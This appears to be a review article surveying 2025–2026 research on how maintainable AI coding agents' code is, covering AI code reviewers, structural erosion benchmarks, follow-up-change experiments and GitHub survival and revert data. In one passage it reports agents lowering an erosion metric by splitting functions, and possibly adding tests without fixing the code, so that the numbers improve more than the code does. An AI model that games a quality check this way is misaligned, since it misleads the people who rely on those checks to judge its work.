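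Familiarity with AI may explain this result. Butler and colleagues cite a study at a large Chinese technology company where reviewers rated engineers 9% less competent if they had used AI. The whole difference came from reviewers who hadn't adopted the tools. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code. Some of them may also have overlooked the note, since the researchers didn't check with everyone that they had seen it.

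Neither experiment reports how many of the planted faults people found, the result we would most like to know. Discouragingly, some of the Microsoft engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the experiment the researchers began requiring at least one.

### AI reviewers

If people can't keep up, other models could review the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by agents between January 2024 and April 2026. AI tools had reviewed 248,641 of them (8.8%). In 208,145 cases, the same product had written and reviewed the code. These are minimum counts because the method misses tools that leave no signature. People may also have reviewed the same changes.

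The best recent test of accuracy is *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), by Shen, Zhang and Wang. They used 90 patches (small code changes) that agents had written for Django, a popular tool for building websites. All 90 passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark METR used, but a stricter set of tests and a manual check indicated that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at three levels of effort, and could run code and write their own tests.

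| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted: low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches rejected at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 11% |

More effort helped, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. How much such a reviewer improves a project depends on how many bad patches arrive. Let w be the share of incoming patches that are wrong, m the share of wrong patches the reviewer accepts, and f the share of correct patches it rejects. The share of accepted patches that are correct is then

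(1 − w)(1 − f) / [(1 − w)(1 − f) + w·m].

The researchers estimate that about 16.7% of Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong, so without a reviewer, 83% of merged patches are correct. Opus 5.5 at high effort accepts 45% of the wrong patches and rejects 6% of the correct ones, which raises the share of merged patches that are correct to 91%. This nearly halves the proportion of wrong patches, and each review costs about 12 cents.

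The models may have done better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model that compared the failing test with the original bug report judged that the report didn't ask for the behaviour being tested. Approving some of those patches may therefore have been reasonable. Shen and Zhang had no obvious motive to make AI reviewers look bad, since they work for Trust My Bot, whose own software has a model review every change. They told the reviewers not to reject code for its style, so the experiment covers bugs but not clumsy code.

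An AI reviewer may also miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, especially if both are the same model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments on Python functions with one planted bug each. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a miscalculated leap year, in every run. Its detection rate for bugs that required knowledge of a particular field ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values, and in all five runs Claude complained about something else and declared the code correct. Models from other companies also varied widely, so switching to a different reviewer doesn't guarantee a better result.

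AI reviewers may work better alongside people than in place of them. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) compares comments from several review agents with human reviewers' comments on the same changes, and reports that the agents often commented on different aspects of the code than the humans did.

### Testing instead of review

Luu argues that review is a weak way to catch bugs, whoever does it, and that companies would ship fewer bugs if they put the effort into testing instead. The argument draws on roughly a decade at Centaur, a small company that designed Intel-compatible processors. Centaur didn't review code by default, and engineers asked for a second opinion only when something seemed especially tricky.

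The company relied on randomised testing, the method fuzzers use on software. When Luu left in 2013, about 1,000 machines were running tests day and night for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. About 80% of the machines generated and ran new tests, and the rest repeated tests that had once exposed a bug. Repeating all of those took three months, so engineers ran a ten-minute selection before submitting a change. Almost nobody wrote tests by hand. Luu thinks that running the same test a thousand times a day finds far fewer bugs than running a thousand different ones.

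Luu says Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu guesses that typical software companies ship perhaps a thousand times as many per person, and so finds it odd when they call giving up review too risky. As an experiment, Centaur once had a group of people read all of its code, and Luu recalls that they found a low single-digit number of bugs. Luu concedes that people who reviewed code more often would have found more, but thinks even the best reviewer would find far fewer bugs per hour than Centaur's median test engineer.

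Agents strengthen the case for testing, because one person can now generate more code than ten people can read. When Luu compared randomised testing with simply asking a model to find bugs, testing usually found a bug sooner, found more bugs and raised fewer false alarms. Running code also helps models check their own claims. When Luu asked agents to explain when a bug had first appeared, they were wrong about half the time. Making them run code to check their explanations removed most of the errors.

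Luu reports having since made the method work on every kind of software that people said it wouldn't suit. Luu has heard many versions of the objection that processors are unusual. A processor has to follow a detailed specification, so a test can check whether an answer is right, but nobody may have written down what a shopping website should do in every odd case. Others who tried the method found bugs quickly, including some in major web browsers.

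Centaur also spent about 55% of its effort on testing and employed specialists with decades of experience, so the lack of review was one of several ways it differed from an ordinary software company. Luu thinks the method matters more than the amount of effort, but the evidence is one person's experience, without published bug counts or a comparison group.

A company also can't get Centaur's results just by telling a model to write the tests. Luu found that models write poor tests unless the user gives them detailed instructions. Even when Luu told a model which inputs to vary, it combined them badly. Luu's remedy is to use failures to improve the tests. In one system, agents read customers' complaints, propose fixes and try to add tests that would have caught each bug. People still review those fixes because Luu's employer requires it.

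Better tests of behaviour would still miss surplus code like that in toHeaderValue. Luu acknowledges that for almost any real task, one correct solution can be better than another. A team would need to measure that difference too before it could let agents work without review. Luu finds that agents are bad at designing such measurements.

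## Does AI-written code become harder to change?

A clumsy design causes few problems until someone has to change the code, so a reviewer who approves one may never find out what problems it caused. Researchers have tried to measure these problems by having agents build a program and then asking them for a series of changes.

### Extending one's own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages in total. At the first stage of each problem, an agent writes a program from scratch based on a description. At each later stage, it gets new requirements and its own files from the stage before, but no record of the earlier conversation. The descriptions cover only what a user can observe, such as which command to type and what the program should print, so the agent chooses the internal design. It never sees the tests.

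In a problem called code_search, the agent builds a command-line program that searches a folder of source code. At stage 1, the program searches Python files for exact words or simple text patterns. Stage 2 adds JavaScript and C++. At stage 3, the user can search for code with a certain structure, such as a call to a particular function with any arguments. This requires the program to break each file into its grammatical parts, which differ between languages. Stage 4 adds automatic corrections to the code it finds, and stage 5 adds Go, Rust and Java.

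An agent can finish stage 1 fastest by writing all the Python-specific code directly into the search function. It then has to rework the program at stages 2 and 5, whereas an agent that keeps language-specific code separate can add a language without changing much else. In one solution, the function find_matches_in_file had grown to 117 lines by stage 5, with branches for every kind of rule in a single loop.

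The quick version isn't obviously wrong at stage 1, though. Willison's definition of good code includes doing no more than the job needs, and the job at that stage was to search Python files. The main hint of later requirements was that each search rule could include a list of languages, which at that stage could contain only Python. A careful programmer might write the short version first and reorganise it at stage 2. The code becomes harder to change when the programmer instead keeps the old structure and adds branches to it.

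### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measure this trouble as structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complex. They start from cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which equals the number of points where the code can branch, plus one. They combine it with the function's length in source lines (SLOC) to get what they call its mass:

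mass = CC · √SLOC

erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions).

Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and two functions with a CC of 5 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 5 × √25 = 25. Erosion is 200/250, or 0.8. If a programmer splits the large function into four, each with a CC of 5 and 25 lines, no function is above the cutoff and erosion falls to 0.

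Such a split often helps, because someone fixing a bug may have to read 25 lines instead of 100. But the four smaller functions have 16 branching points in total, compared with 19 in the original, so most of the decisions remain. If the four functions depend heavily on one another, a reader has to follow the same logic through all of them, and the program can be harder to understand even though its erosion has fallen from 0.8 to 0.

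The cutoff also makes erosion jump. A 100-line function with a CC of 10 adds nothing to erosion. One more branch raises its CC to 11 and its mass to 110, all of which counts. In a program that also contains the two small functions, that branch raises erosion from 0 to 0.69.

The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of long-winded code. The patterns include creating a variable that the program uses only once, and checking for an empty list before a loop that would do nothing with one anyway. Orlanski and colleagues took some of the patterns from complaints on social media, so the measure partly reflects programmers' tastes.

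### The agents' results

None of the 15 models in the May 2026 version of the study completed all the stages of any problem. To fully pass a stage, a program must also pass the tests from every earlier stage, so one early mistake can keep it from fully passing any later stage. The table therefore also gives the share of stages where the program passed all the new tests, and the share where it passed the core tests, which cover behaviour stated or shown in the description.

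| Model | All tests | New tests only | Core tests only | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

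The best models usually got the main behaviour right but missed something less obvious. Good behaviour also didn't guarantee good structure. Opus 4.6 had the highest core score of the 15 models, yet about three-quarters of its code's complexity was in overly complex functions.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In a problem called forge, the main function in Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages and its CC rose from 13 to 92, which raised its mass from about 80 to about 1,425. At first the function used Python's standard tool for reading the options a user types after a command. By the end, Opus had replaced it with a handwritten loop that had a pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven options. As in the toHeaderValue case, the model wrote out at length what an existing routine already did.

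Agents passed the core tests at 64.6% of stages at the start of the problems but only 35.5% at the end, and the average cost of a stage more than doubled. Bad structure may be the cause, but later stages may also be harder. Erosion at one stage had almost no correlation with passing the next (−0.018) and only a weak one with the next stage's cost (0.167). Program length correlated more strongly with both (−0.212 and 0.502), perhaps because programs are longest at the later stages. The results show that agents' code gets more tangled, but they don't establish that this causes the failures.

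### Comparison with human projects

Programs that people write also deteriorate, so Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same measures for 473 open-source Python projects. The latest versions of these projects averaged 0.19 for verbosity and 0.34 for erosion. The agents' code averaged 0.44 for verbosity, 2.3 times as high, and 0.68 for erosion, twice as high.

Less popular human projects, which may be less polished, also score well. Those with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, averaged 0.21 and 0.33, much the same as the most popular ones. A few respected projects score badly. The transformers library, which many people use to run language models, has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average. It has a separate file for each model design, and the files repeat much of the same code. This can be a sensible choice, since developers can change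 one design without risking the others.

Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects and 77% of the agents' runs, while verbosity rose in 68% and 75.5%. Erosion also rose by much less in the human projects, typically by 0.0053 from one sampled version to the next, compared with 0.0264 per stage for the agents. These steps aren't equivalent, because a stage always adds new features, while the researchers sampled up to 30 versions from each project's whole history, so two neighbouring samples could differ by a small fix or by years of work. The difference in speed is therefore weaker evidence than the difference in level.

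### Prompts that ask for quality

In the main experiment, Orlanski and colleagues used a plain prompt with instructions to meet the specification but none about code quality. They also tried two prompts that asked for good code. In the "anti-slop" prompt, they told agents to avoid oversized functions, unnecessary checks, heavy nesting and similar faults. In the "plan-first" prompt, they told agents to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then tidy it up. The table compares the anti-slop prompt with the plain one.

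| Model | Erosion: plain | Anti-slop | Verbosity: plain | Anti-slop | Stages fully passed: plain | Anti-slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average human project. Models can evidently write tidier code than they do by default, which fits the idea that their training doesn't reward tidiness. Some of the improvement may be superficial, because the prompt lists several faults that the verbosity measure counts.

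With GPT-5.5, tidier code also came with slightly worse results. The model fully passed 29 of the 196 stages with the plain prompt and 18 with the anti-slop one. GPT-5.3 Codex showed no such loss. The two quality prompts raised the cost of a stage by an average of 12.1%.

With both prompts, the code started out better but then generally deteriorated about as fast as before, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per stage. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved from start to finish. The wording of that prompt may partly explain the decline in the other cases. From stage 2 onwards, it also instructed agents to focus only on adding the new features, which they could reasonably take as a reason to leave the old structure alone. But quality also declined with the plan-first prompt, which instructed agents to reorganise their code.

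### Feedback after every change

In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) got much better results by giving agents feedback while they worked. They ran four newer models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash) on 35 of the same problems. In one set of runs, the agent received a general reminder about readable, simple and well-tested code each time it changed a file. In another, it also received a list of any functions it had just changed whose CC was above 6, with a request to reduce their CC to 6. In a third set, it received no messages.

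The reminder alone reduced erosion at the last stage by 0.13 to 0.38, depending on the model. For Haiku, erosion fell from roughly 0.43 to 0.05. Adding the list kept average erosion at or below 0.022 at every stage for all four models. The decline that Orlanski and colleagues observed is avoidable, at least by this measure.

Without messages, the other three models finished with erosion of about 0.63 to 0.83, so newer models don't reliably avoid the problem on their own. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which are averages over all stages. The experiment also didn't include the strongest current models.

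Agents can reduce erosion to almost nothing just by splitting functions, as the worked example showed. To check for this, Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function called from only one place were still part of its caller. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement on these problems remained. But the total number of branches in those models' programs fell by 14% to 21%, which splitting alone can't explain. The researchers also read 20 of the largest reductions by DeepSeek and GLM and judged that 17 had divided the code into sensible, testable parts. So the agents did simplify their code, but by less than the erosion figures suggest.

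The lists of complex functions didn't make the programs work better. The share of hidden tests that programs passed at the last stage changed by an average of 0.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +1.8). Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in much larger programs. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it with this method.

They also gave agents lists of lines that no test had run, the kind of check that exposed the surplus padding in toHeaderValue. The lists didn't reduce erosion, and they increased it for three of the models. The programmer working on toHeaderValue responded by rewriting the function, but an agent can add a test and leave the code unchanged.

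### Longer projects with newer models

The strongest models still struggle to complete a long series of changes. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, with two to four hours for each step. In one task, the agent writes a program that runs code written in Lua 5.1, then updates it in stages to support Lua 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing every step in 18.5% of its attempts. On 38 of the tasks, no model completed every step.

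A low score of this kind doesn't show that early code caused later failures. The tasks average about eight steps, and an agent with an 81% chance of passing each step, regardless of what came before, would complete about 18.5% of eight-step tasks (0.81⁸ ≈ 0.185). Zeng and colleagues also mainly tested how the programs behaved and how fast they ran. In some checks they inspected the code itself, for example to confirm that the agent had used the required language or removed outdated features, but they didn't grade how well the agent had organised it.

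Users often refine a request after trying what the agent has built. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) imitates this by giving agents new requirements during a project and telling them when they have failed to meet one. The best of 12 models completed 72.1% of the 61 tasks. But when the models failed a stage, they fixed it within two corrections only 15.4% of the time.

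### The same change on two versions of the code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether agents' code is harder to extend by requesting the same change to agent-written and human-written versions of a program. Using tasks from four existing benchmarks, they removed the contents of certain functions in a real project and asked an agent to write them again. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the project's existing tests and did not already include the change they planned to request. Then they asked an agent to make that change twice, once with the agent's version of the functions and once with the original human version.

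The table shows how the success rate changed, in percentage points, when the agent built on agent-written code instead of human-written code.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

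Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, the summary for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, calls the effect consistent, which is a little too strong for these figures. Some of the differences are also tiny. Claude's 6.2-point gain on FeatBench, for example, is one task out of 16.

The totals are more convincing. Across all models and benchmarks, there were 454 cases in which the agent succeeded with one version of the code and failed with the other. In 64% of them, it succeeded with the human code. Each agent had only one attempt at each task, so luck must account for many of these cases, but luck alone should have split them about evenly.

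Changes to how the first piece of code checked its inputs or handled errors predicted which version would succeed, but the usual measures of its complexity and length did not. For example, an agent might return an empty value where the original reported an error. The existing tests passed despite the difference, but a later change could depend on it. If the agent's first version differed from the human one in this way, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. A model used to classify the failures on agent code attributed about a fifth of them to such a difference, and most of the others remain unexplained.

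This may not be due to design quality at all. The tests for the follow-up problem come from the project's history, so developers wrote them to fit the human version. An agent's error handling could be just as sensible and still fail them. Patel and colleagues measured how well agent code supports the project's next step, which depends on both how easy the code is to change and how well it matches the project's unwritten expectations.

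Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, suggest that agents also struggle because their own earlier changes make code harder to modify. They used 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later change twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from its own. Its success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on average when it started from its own work. The gap was 14 points when the program also had to pass all the earlier tests.

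Two-thirds of the agents' own starting versions already failed at least one earlier test. Agents weren't asked to fix these faults and rarely did, and only 1.9% of the changes that started from such code ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and the agent hadn't already solved the next task by accident, the disadvantage disappeared, and agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). These results suggest that agents have trouble with their earlier code mainly because it is wrong, and that adequate code causes the next agent little trouble.

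That seems to conflict with the findings of Patel and colleagues, who also used only code that passed the existing tests. The follow-up tasks may explain the difference. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, the next problem concerned functions the agent had just rewritten, so small differences in behaviour could easily matter. Pan and colleagues used more loosely connected changes, over a quarter of which were unrelated to the earlier ones. Their projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python. A typical change by the developers affected 17 lines, so poor structure had little chance to get in the way.

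A third comparison, *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (2026), tested agents on longer histories. Its test, SWE-STEP, has 168 tasks made up of 963 successive pull requests from six Python projects. Testing each pull request separately, from a clean copy of the project, overstated the agents' ability by up to 20 percentage points. Even when their code passed the tests, agents added more technical debt than human developers did, and more cognitive complexity, a measure that increases when code is deeply nested. This supports the finding that agents' code gets more tangled, but the 20-point gap could come from faults inherited from earlier pull requests, as in the work of Pan and colleagues, rather than from the tangling.

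### When people make the next change

In all of these experiments, an agent made the next change, but in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), people did. The trial had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to new participants, who had to extend them without AI.

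The new developers took about as long with either kind of code, and the quality of what they wrote didn't differ significantly. The researchers measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls as analysis software detects more signs of poor design. CodeScene, which produces the score, employs Borg. A further statistical analysis suggested that any benefit from AI was at most small and very uncertain. In the earlier phase, the median completion time was 30.7% lower for developers who used assistants, so they saved time without leaving noticeably more work for the next person.

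This doesn't contradict the results for agents, because the trial took place in late 2024, when assistants mostly completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat. Developers still chose what to keep and how to fit it into the program, so they could have removed clumsy suggestions before anyone else saw them. The agents in SlopCodeBench had nobody to correct them.

Borg and colleagues tested only one round of further work, so their experiment could easily have missed a problem that becomes serious after ten rounds. In SlopCodeBench, erosion in the agents' code rose by 0.026 per stage. At that rate, one more change would add very little compared with the ordinary variation between programs (a standard deviation of 0.20), but seven more would add about 0.18.

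People may also cope better or worse than agents with awkward code. A person can notice that an error message makes no sense and ask a colleague, but may tire of reading a 240-line function that an agent takes in at once. None of these experiments tested people extending code that an agent had written unaided. Patel and colleagues considered such an experiment but would have needed to recruit a very large number of developers. Records of real projects can show whether agents' code survives, but researchers have less control over who wrote what than in an experiment. A team that plans to throw a program away and have an agent rewrite it may not care how easy the original is to extend.

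### One agent's work up close

Complexity scores don't capture many faults that an experienced programmer would notice. When Doernenburg had agents add GitLab support to CCMenu, the code misused an empty string to represent a missing token, among other problems. An agent also suggested adding a cache, a store of earlier results that saves fetching them again. The program didn't need one, and the agent couldn't explain the suggestion.

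Another fault came from copying an existing design too closely. The agent modelled its GitLab code on the program's GitHub code. The categories of user and organisation overlap on GitHub in a way that they don't on GitLab, but the agent still wrote complicated code to handle the overlap. Doernenburg pointed it to the right page of the documentation, but that wasn't enough to correct the mistake and he had to intervene further.

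The agent also ignored existing functions for building web addresses and duplicated their logic in several places. Some of the copies left out a feature that lets developers send requests to a different address during testing. The program worked for ordinary users, but the testing feature would have worked only in some places. Anyone who later changed how the program built addresses would have had to find every copy.

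Doernenburg still thought the newer of his two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was good enough to use regularly. But an erosion score would mostly miss the faults, because a small duplicate function has low cyclomatic complexity (CC), and so does a call that passes an empty string.

Newer models can still duplicate what a program already has, sometimes on a larger scale. *sudo L7* (2026), which tests whether agents show the judgement of senior engineers, describes a task in which a user wanted to split donations, which the software could already do. Claude Opus 5.5 built a second system for it, with 267 passing tests. It should have pointed to the existing feature and asked what else the user needed.

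## What do the records of real projects show?

The controlled tests of maintenance covered only a handful of changes, on tasks the researchers had picked. GitHub keeps a dated record of every change to a public project, so researchers can follow an agent's code for months after someone merges it. But nobody assigns agents to real projects at random, so a difference between agents' code and people's may have causes other than who wrote it.

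One cause is that agents and people do different tasks. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that in popular GitHub projects, the typical pull request by Claude Code changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for the typical human one. Developers may also give agents routine tasks and keep the delicate ones for themselves.

AI use is also often unlabelled. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, checked 200 pull requests labelled as human-written in their data and estimated that 5.5% showed signs of AI authorship. The true share is probably higher, because code that a developer pastes in from a chat leaves no trace. Unlabelled AI code in the human group tends to make the human and AI groups look more alike than they are.

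Finally, projects that use agents differ from those that don't. In the same data, projects with code by Devin had a median of nine contributors, compared with four in the rest. If larger teams rewrite their code sooner, Devin's code will look short-lived regardless of its quality.

### Faults and upkeep after merging

Kraishan used the same 33,596 agent pull requests as Ehsani and colleagues and added 4,027 by people, from projects that also had agent pull requests. All date from December 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan searched 1.35 million added lines, from 8,933 of the pull requests, for signs of eight kinds of security weakness, such as a password written directly into the code. At least one sign appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Unlike the study of 1,210 merged fixes, this one compares agents with people, but a text search can't show whether an attacker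 could exploit what it finds.

The agents ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code. Claude Code's figure may be high largely because its pull requests are long, and a longer change has more places for a fault. Per line, all five agents were close to the human level.

Kraishan then followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. For each pull request, Kraishan counted later commits (saved changes) to the file it had changed most. Some of these commits were reverts, which undo an earlier change.

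| Author | Merged pull requests | Share reverted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people, and in opposite directions. Codex supplied three-quarters of the agents' pull requests, which lowers their combined revert rate. The figures in the table give a rate of 7.7% for all five agents, which is below the human rate, but 13.0% for the four agents other than Codex. Kraishan concludes that "AI-generated code" is too broad a category, because on several measures the agents differ more from one another than from people.

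The revert rates may be too high. Kraishan identified reverts by the wording of commit messages, so some may have undone a different change to the same file. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, counted a revert only if it named the original pull request, and found that projects reverted 0.3% of one group's pull requests within 30 days. That group worked on different projects and the period was shorter than in Kraishan's study, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

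Kraishan also measured churn, the number of follow-up commits per 100 changed lines. The median was 5.3 for people and 0.5 for Claude Code. This gap is weak evidence that Claude Code's work needs less upkeep, because its typical pull request was about 9.5 times as long. With the same number of follow-up commits, that difference in length alone would reduce 5.3 to about 0.56. The unadjusted counts of follow-up commits show only a negligible difference between Claude Code and people.

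None of the five agents produced code that needed measurably more upkeep per line than code written by people. Kraishan suggests that agents may write cautious, conventional code, or that people may give them small, well-defined jobs, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Ninety days is also too short to reveal a design that starts causing problems after two years.

### How long agents' code survives

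Researchers have also measured how long code lasts before someone changes it, but their results disagree. According to Rahman and colleagues, Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines outlasted those of every agent they studied, while Xia and Miller found little difference. Rahman and colleagues had earlier reported that agents' lines lasted longer than human-written ones.

To find out why, the researchers measured the same 644,177 lines of code in many ways. The lines came from 2,794 pull requests that 215 projects had merged before August 2025. The researchers followed each line until someone changed or deleted it, or until the end of the year.

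They report hazard ratios, which compare how likely an agent's line and a human line are to change at any given moment. If 10 in 10,000 of the remaining human lines change on some day, a ratio of 0.8 means that 8 in 10,000 of the agent's remaining lines change that day. A ratio below 1 therefore means that the agent's code lasts longer. For Devin, the result depended heavily on the method.

| How Rahman and colleagues compared Devin's code with human code | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
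|---|---|---|
| Every line counts once | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Every pull request counts once | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Every block of consecutive added lines counts once | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
| Lines, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
| Lines, only pull requests followed for at least eight months | 1.70 | 1.00 to 2.90 |
| Lines, only the 31 projects with both kinds of code | 0.62 | 0.29 to 1.35 |
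| Lines, each compared only within its own project | 1.06 | 0.41 to 2.08 |
| Lines, including generated and third-party files | 0.39 | 0.15 to 1.04 |

The first three rows differ only in the unit they count. When every line counts equally, Devin's code seems to last slightly longer than people's. But a single pull request to the pdfme project contains 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's code, and only 4.8% of those lines changed. When every pull request counts equally, that one has no more weight than a two-line fix, and Devin's code seems to change sooner than people's. Counting blocks raises the ratio further. All three units are valid, but lines suit questions about the total amount of code, while pull requests suit questions about a typical contribution.

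Changing the minimum follow-up time has a similar effect. Every line in the main analysis had at least five months of follow-up. Requiring eight months excludes 142 pull requests that projects had merged too recently, including the giant one, and raises the ratio for Devin's code from 0.90 to 1.70. Excluding those pull requests caused the increase. When Rahman and colleagues followed the smaller group for only five months, the ratio was still 1.72.

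The ratio also depends on the comparison group. It is 0.90 when Devin's lines are compared with human lines from all the projects, 0.62 in only the 31 projects that contain both kinds of line, and 1.06 when each line is compared only with others in its own project.

The last row includes files generated by a tool or copied from another project. Almost all of the lines in these files (96%) were in human pull requests, most of them in one file. Projects replace such files wholesale, so human code appears to change far more often.

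Most of the intervals are wide because lines in the same project change together. One commit can rewrite hundreds of them, so the 644,177 lines provide much less information than the same number of independent lines would. Devin's first ratio is 0.90, and its logarithm is about −0.11. If an analyst treats all the lines as independent, the standard error of that logarithm is 0.008. The logarithm is then nearly 14 standard errors from zero, and it would seem almost certain that the ratio differs from 1. Allowing for the grouping by project raises the standard error to 0.38. The logarithm is then only about 0.3 standard errors from zero, which is almost no evidence of a difference.

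Rahman and colleagues compared Devin's code with human code across projects in 22 ways. When they treated lines as independent, Devin's code changed significantly sooner in 15 of the comparisons. When they accounted for lines being grouped by project, the difference remained significant in only three, about as many as chance would produce. This doesn't show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code, because only 31 projects contained both, and the comparison within those projects could reliably detect only a difference of about threefold or more.

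Results for the other four agents were more consistent, with their lines lasting longer than human lines in 42 of 44 analyses, significantly so in 24. Most of the evidence comes from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same projects (hazard ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.95). Rahman and colleagues also repeated Kraishan's churn comparison on their own data. After accounting for which project each pull request came from, they found no significant difference in churn between any agent and people, so some of the differences between agents may be differences between projects. They didn't repeat the comparison of reverts.

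Even if we could measure code survival perfectly, it would be an uncertain sign of quality. One commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy a formatting check, which had little to do with how well they were designed. People may also soon change good code because they are building on it. Bad code, such as the original toHeaderValue, could survive for years because nobody uses it or wants to risk changing it.

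Rahman and colleagues had three language models classify the commits by purpose, then corrected the results for the models' errors. About 24% of the commits that changed agents' code fixed a defect, the same share as for human code. People, rather than agents, made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code.

### Before and after adopting Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined how an agent affects a whole project, which tracking individual lines can't show. The study identified 806 GitHub projects that added a settings file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had no such file.

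The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences to separate Cursor's effect from growth that would have happened anyway. It compares the change in projects that adopted Cursor with the change in similar projects that didn't. Suppose a project's complexity rises from 100 to 150 after adoption, while that of similar projects rises by 10%. Without Cursor, the project would probably have reached 110, so the estimated effect is 150/110, an increase of 36%. This works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without Cursor. Their earlier trends were consistent with that but can't prove it.

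The gain in speed was large but lasted only two months. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. The increase in commits shrank to 14.5% in the second month, and after that neither measure was significantly above the expected level.

The decline in quality lasted longer. On average, warnings from SonarQube, the program that checked the 1,210 fixes, rose by 30% and cognitive complexity by 42%. Both were still higher at the end of the six months the researchers plotted. The share of duplicated lines didn't change significantly.

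Most of this seems to come from teams writing more code rather than worse code. A team that writes twice as much code at its usual standard will have about twice as many warnings. In a second analysis, He and colleagues estimated how size, speed and quality affected one another over time. Compared with projects that were growing in the same way, those using Cursor had about 9% more complexity and no significant increase in warnings.

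The second analysis also suggests that complexity slows later work, but not enough to explain why the gain in speed disappeared. Complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel that gain. He and his colleagues think many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. As evidence, they found that work was still faster in months when developers changed their Cursor settings, a sign of continued use. But developers may change their settings more when they have a lot of work to do.

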